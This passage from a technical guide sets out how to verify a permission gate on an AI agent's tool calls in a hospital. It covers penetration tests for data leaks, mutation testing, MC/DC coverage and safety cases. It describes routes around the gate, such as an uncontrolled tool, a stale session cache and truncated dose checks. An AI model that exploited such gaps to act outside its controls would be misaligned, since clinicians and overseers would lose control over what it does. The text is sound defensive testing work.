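One confirmed leak proves that the system broke Commitment C. A report without findings shows only that these testers, with the access and time they had, got no data across the boundary in this version of the system. The strength of that evidence depends on what they tried. Finding no leak in two weeks with the source code, a scripted model and permission to reboot would be good evidence, while finding none in an afternoon of typing requests into the chat window would be very little, even though the two reports might have the same summary.

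Attempts can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) reports attacks on several defended models using a published program that improves its texts by trial and error. For most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded once, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers drew no conclusion about robustness from this and limited their claims to fixed attacks. On the ward, every attempt to send data out would fail if the mail server were down. The testers should therefore check that a permitted message to patient 17's nurse arrives. They should also send a marker to the outside mailbox by hand to confirm that they would notice a leak.

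The formula for clean runs doesn't apply to penetration tests, because an adaptive attacker learns from each attempt and the next attacker may take a different approach. The 15,000 failed attacks on the output filter show that one method of attack didn't work, but not how likely another is to succeed.

The result also goes out of date. A new tool such as `repeat_order`, a new cache or a changed network rule can open a route that didn't exist during the test, and then the testers have to look again.

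## Measuring the tests and combining the methods

When every test passes, either the enforcement code is right or the tests are too weak to show that it's wrong. To find out which, a tester can break the code on purpose and run the tests again.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of the code, each with one small change. Each copy is a mutant. The test suite kills a mutant if at least one test passes on the original and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is

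killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

where an equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original. The table shows three mutants of the ward's gate.

| Change to the gate | Test that kills the mutant |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the line that checks the stop switch | An approved order after a clinician presses stop. The original denies it and the mutant allows it. |
| Replace `approval and not approval.used` with `approval` | A second order on one approval. The original denies it and the mutant allows it. |
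| Move the lines for `send_message` above those for `read_record` | None. Each call names only one tool, so it reaches the same rule as before. |

A suite with both tests scores 2 out of 2. Without the test for a second order, it scores 1 out of 2, and the surviving mutant shows which test is missing.

No program can recognise every equivalent mutant. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) approximate the check by giving a language model several attempts to write a test that distinguishes the mutant from the original, and they discard the mutant if all attempts fail. For rules written in Cedar, the solver that compares two sets of policies can determine whether a mutant is equivalent to the original.

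The score depends on which changes the program makes. For access rules, *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) turns permissions into prohibitions, turns prohibitions into permissions, and adds rules to test the default decision. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also mutates what surrounds the rules, such as the caller's identity, the order of the trace and the handling of repeated requests. Each of its mutants has an expected reason for rejection, so an unrelated error doesn't count as a detection. A similar mutant of the ward's harness would skip the gate for one tool, as `repeat_order` does.

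Mutation testing can expose gaps in a checker that its developers consider finished. *Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn written policies into graphs of permissions. The researchers tested the program that checks these graphs by creating mutants, which are graphs with deliberate errors. At first the checker detected none of the mutants with an invented permission, because it derived its tests from the policy's sentences and no sentence mentioned that permission. After the researchers required every permission to cite a sentence, the checker detected all of these mutants. It now detects 99.7% of 918 mutants, and a run takes about 18 seconds per policy document. However, it detected only 37.7% of plausible mistakes that widened someone's access, so a score near 100% can hide a weakness if the mutants are easy to detect.

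A checker can also be too strict, so *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) measures wrongful rejections as well as wrongful acceptances. After the researchers closed a gap in one rule, their checker accepted none of 269 scripts with a harmful change and rejected none of 142 with a harmless one.

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), Xiong, Ge and colleagues took ten open-source agents and mutated the harness code that depends on the model's output. The agents' own tests killed 33.6% of the mutants on average. The true score is somewhat higher, because the researchers didn't remove equivalent mutants from the total. About 38% of mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% survived even though a test ran the changed code. Kimi Code had the best tests, which ran 93% of these lines but killed only 71% of the mutants. A test can run a line without checking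 what it does, which is why *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls coverage a weak proxy for fault detection and prefers mutation testing.

Mutation testing with a live model takes many runs, and the results are harder to interpret. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) mutated the configuration of ten agent systems and used 29,601 agent runs to score four test suites. Three simple suites, such as one with a test or two per agent, detected 40–56% of the 177 mutants that could lead to a forbidden call. The fourth suite, which tried every forbidden pair of agent and tool, necessarily detected all of them because the researchers counted only mutants that it could expose. The simple suites missed many mutants because the model seldom tried a forbidden call unprompted. On the ward, a scripted model would propose the call every time, so one run per test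 would be enough.

### Rule coverage

Rule coverage measures whether the tests have made each rule both allow and deny a call. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) uses a looser definition, in which a rule is covered once it takes part in evaluating a request. To cover the ward's gate, the tests need one allowed and one denied call for each of its three tools, plus one call to an unknown tool, which the gate should always deny.

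Tests with full rule coverage would have exposed two of the faulty rules that Yu and colleagues found. The rule with the misspelt `recipients` never denied anything, and the authentication rule never allowed anything. But Xiong and colleagues found that existing tests exercised every outcome of only 15 of 30 sampled policy checks.

Rules about combinations of calls need their own tests. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) removed such rules from one version of their gate, including a rule against reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside server. That version still passed all 12 tests of single calls, but it allowed four forbidden workflows.

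### Modified condition/decision coverage

The ward's rule for orders can deny a call for several reasons, and testing any one of them satisfies rule coverage. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, because the tests must show that each condition independently affects the outcome (Chilenski and Miller, 1994, *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*). *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) summarizes the aviation standard DO-178C as also requiring every condition and the whole decision to be true in at least one test and false in another.

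Suppose the gate allows an order if it is approved, nobody has pressed stop, and the patient is the right one:

approved ∧ ¬stopped ∧ right patient

Four tests are enough:

| Test | Approved | Stopped | Right patient | Outcome | Only difference from test 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | ALLOW | |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | DENY | Approval |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | DENY | Stop |
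| 4 | Yes | No | No | DENY | Patient |

In each of tests 2 to 4, changing one condition alone changes the outcome. These tests would reveal the mistake if a programmer left out one of the three conditions, reversed it, or wrote "or" instead of "and" in one place.

With n conditions, MC/DC takes at least n + 1 tests, while the number of combinations is 2<sup>n</sup>. For 20 conditions that is 21 tests in place of 1,048,576. The saving has a price. Suppose a programmer wrote

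(approved = right patient) ∧ ¬stopped

This faulty gate gives the correct answer in all four tests, and the tests satisfy MC/DC for it. But it allows an unapproved order for the wrong patient, because it checks whether the two answers are equal and both are "no". The gate has only three conditions, so the tester should run all eight combinations.

MC/DC also can't reveal a missing condition. The rule above doesn't mention the dose, so the four tests reach 100% coverage while the gate allows any dose. Tests with full coverage could also miss the truncated doses, because covering the dose comparison in `find_approval` takes only one matching pair and one differing pair, such as 1 mg and 5 mg. Mutation testing has a similar limit, because it can only change rules that are already in the code.

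### Which method finds which bug

The table sets the four planted bugs against the methods. The proof column includes random comparison of the production gate with a proved model.

| Bug | Scripted scenarios | Property-based tests | Model checking | Proof and comparison | Penetration test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `repeat_order` skips the gate | Found if the script calls every registered tool | Found if the commands go through the harness; missed if they go straight to the gate | Missed, because the model leaves out this tool | Missed, because both examine the gate that the tool skips | Found if the testers try every tool and read the pharmacy's record |
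| The gate truncates doses | Missed, because 500 mg and 5 g differ after truncation | Found if the generator makes doses that are close together | Missed, because the model has no doses | The proof misses it; the comparison finds it with close doses | Found only if someone tries fractions of a milligram |
| A lost acknowledgement leaves the approval unused | Missed unless the script drops a reply | Missed unless dropped replies are among the commands | Found in three steps, because the model lets replies go missing | The proof fails at the sending step; comparing single decisions misses it | Found only if the testers may interrupt the pharmacy's replies |
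| A new session gets an old summary | Found if the script reboots the harness and keeps the disk | Found if the commands include such a reboot | Missed, because the model has no sessions or cache | Missed, because the harness loads the summary without a call | Found if the testers may reboot the system and plant markers |

Every success in the table is conditional. One stateful property-based test could find all four bugs, but only if its author thought to include the new tool, close doses, lost replies and reboots. The methods complement one another partly because each makes people consider different things. A modeller must decide what can happen between two steps, the author of a generator must choose a range of doses, and an attacker looks for what the last session left on the disk. Four planted bugs are too few to rank the methods.

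The bugs also break different premises of the argument for testing the gate separately.

| Premise | Bugs that break it | Checks that test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every action passes through the gate | `repeat_order` and the old summary | Scenarios that run the whole harness, attempts to reach the pharmacy directly, penetration tests |
| The facts that the gate reads are true | The lost acknowledgement, which leaves a used approval marked as unused | Model checking of the record-keeping, injected faults, attempts to forge approvals, comparison of the staff directory with the duty roster |
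| The gate denies every forbidden call | The truncated doses | Property-based tests, model checking, proof, comparison with a proved model, rule coverage, MC/DC |

A team that only proves theorems about its decision logic has therefore tested one premise out of three.

### What to rerun after a change

The Alan Turing Institute advises re-evaluating agents continuously, because an agent that behaves safely can become unsafe when its model or tools change. A team doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation each time.

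| Change | Rerun | Results that stay valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Live runs, prompt-injection tests, and a test that the harness reads the new model's raw calls correctly | Property-based tests, model checking and proofs of the gate |
| Prompt | Live runs and prompt-injection tests | All tests with a scripted model |
| Tool list | The scenario that calls every tool, stateful tests and rule coverage; a penetration test if the tool reaches a new system | Proofs about how the rules combine |
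| Rule | Comparison of the old and new rules, property-based tests, rule coverage, MC/DC, mutation tests and replay of recorded runs; model checking if the rule depends on earlier events | Checks of the network and caches |
| Infrastructure, such as the network, a cache or the approval store | Injected faults, connection attempts, searches for markers, and a penetration test after a large change | Tests of the decision logic, if its assumptions about the infrastructure still hold |

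After a model change, the old bound from 300 clean live runs no longer applies.

Testers need a rule for deciding when results from live runs have become worse. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) counts a change as detected if the pass rate falls by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% interval for the drop excludes zero. That rule is reasonable for the share of tasks an agent completes, but too lenient for a commitment, where a single unapproved order should block the release. One of the changes in that study, deleting a clause from the written policy, would make a good test on the ward. With the approval rule deleted from the prompt, the agent may propose more forbidden orders, but none should reach the pharmacy.

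How often to run a check depends on its cost:

- **Every code change.** Scripted scenarios, property-based tests and a small model check belong here, along with a comparison of the rules if they have changed. Cedar's solver took 75 milliseconds on average for a comparison, and TLC finished each *TraceFix* model in under a minute. The time for mutation testing is at most the number of mutants multiplied by the time for the suite. If the ward's gate has 50 mutants and its tests take four seconds, that is about three minutes.
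- **Every release.** The team can add live runs, mutants of the whole harness, injected faults and longer random tests. Random tests that take six hours, like Cedar's, can also run overnight between releases.
- **Periodically, and after a large change.** This is the place for a penetration test, an independent reading of the commitments, and a comparison of the hospital's records with the facts that the gate reads.

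The Alan Turing Institute notes that sandboxed tests can miss integration problems, so the team should repeat a few harmless checks on the deployed system, such as whether the agent's server can connect to the pharmacy without going through the harness.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms write them for regulators. The main claim divides into smaller ones until each is specific enough for a test, proof or inspection to support it.

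One claim in the ward's safety case could be that each approval leads to at most one order:

- **Argument.** Every order goes through one function, which marks the approval as used before it contacts the pharmacy.
- **Evidence about the design.** A proof covers any number of orders.
- **Evidence about the code.** The scenario that calls every tool passes, and so does a replay of the lost acknowledgement.
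- **Evidence about the tests.** A mutant that sends the order before marking the approval fails the replay.
- **Assumptions.** No other program has credentials for the pharmacy, and the record of used approvals survives a restart.
- **Conditions for review.** A new tool or a new connection to the pharmacy reopens the claim.

Each piece of evidence should include the software version it applies to, because a proof about last year's sending function doesn't support a claim about today's.

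The claim is also narrow. The hospital needs separate claims, with different evidence, about the agent's advice and about how clinicians check it.

### What functional-safety standards ask

Functional safety concerns the parts of a system that have to work correctly to prevent harm. IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, gives each safety function a level from 1 to 4. For a function that a system rarely needs, level 4 requires the probability of a dangerous failure on demand to be below 1 in 10,000. By the formula for clean runs, showing this would take about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. For software, the standard also lists development and testing techniques for each level. Its 2010 edition recommends MC/DC at levels 1 to 3 and highly recommends it at level 4. The standard also requires assessors to be more independent as the possible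 harm increases.

DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, has five levels from A to E. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Level B requires tests of both outcomes of every decision, and level C requires tests that run every statement. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. A supplement, DO-333, lets formal analysis replace some of the testing.

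Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report that many aviation developers considered MC/DC difficult and far too expensive. The cost matters less for a gate with a few conditions than for a flight-control program. *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) notes that standards outside aviation also use MC/DC, including ISO 26262 for cars.

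ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes three cases: AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The ward's gate resembles the second case, so the established methods for conventional software apply to it. If a language model judged some of the calls, it would be AI inside the safety function and would need a different kind of evidence. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440.

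None of these documents was written for a gate on an agent's tool calls, and following one voluntarily doesn't make the ward's system compliant. If the system counts as a medical device, the hospital and its supplier also have to consider medical-device law and IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software.

### Four methods and one wrong specification

Scenarios, property-based tests, model checking and proof can all pass because their authors made the same mistake about what the commitment means. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the written rule is wrong, and a 20% chance that the code departs from the rule. If each method independently misses such a departure half the time, the chance that there is one and all four methods miss it is

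0.2 × 0.5<sup>4</sup> = 1.25%

A fifth method of the same quality would halve this figure but would not change the 5%. Dantas and colleagues trace what they call false assurance to this kind of error, in which a formal rule is well formed but has the wrong meaning.

Ravindran and Deochake report such a result well. Their gate classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but they had designed the scenarios alongside the rules. They conclude that the code matches the specification, and they call for mutation tests and scenarios written by independent authors.

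Tests that a language model writes from faulty code can make the faults harder to fix. Charoosaei and colleagues planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a language model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests asserted the faulty behaviour, while 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault. The set-up favours tests that assert the fault, because the model revises each test until it passes, but common test generators work the same way. On the ward, such a test might require the gate to allow 1.9 mg on an approval for 1 mg. The test would fail once somebody repaired the gate, and a hurried programmer might undo the repair.

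Independent authors reduce the risk of a shared mistake. The hospital can give a second person the commitments in plain English, without the code or the formulas, and have that person write scenarios with expected results. If the gate's decision differs from the expected result, there is either a bug or an ambiguity that someone has to settle. Clinicians can help without reading a formula if the questions are concrete, such as "You approved the drug, then pressed stop, then restarted the agent. Should the order go out?"

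But people who work independently still make some of the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same specification, working separately. On a million test inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

A second author also can't supply a rule that the commitments leave out, such as the ban on opioids. The hospital has to get those rules from people who know how orders go wrong, such as pharmacists, and from its own incident reports.
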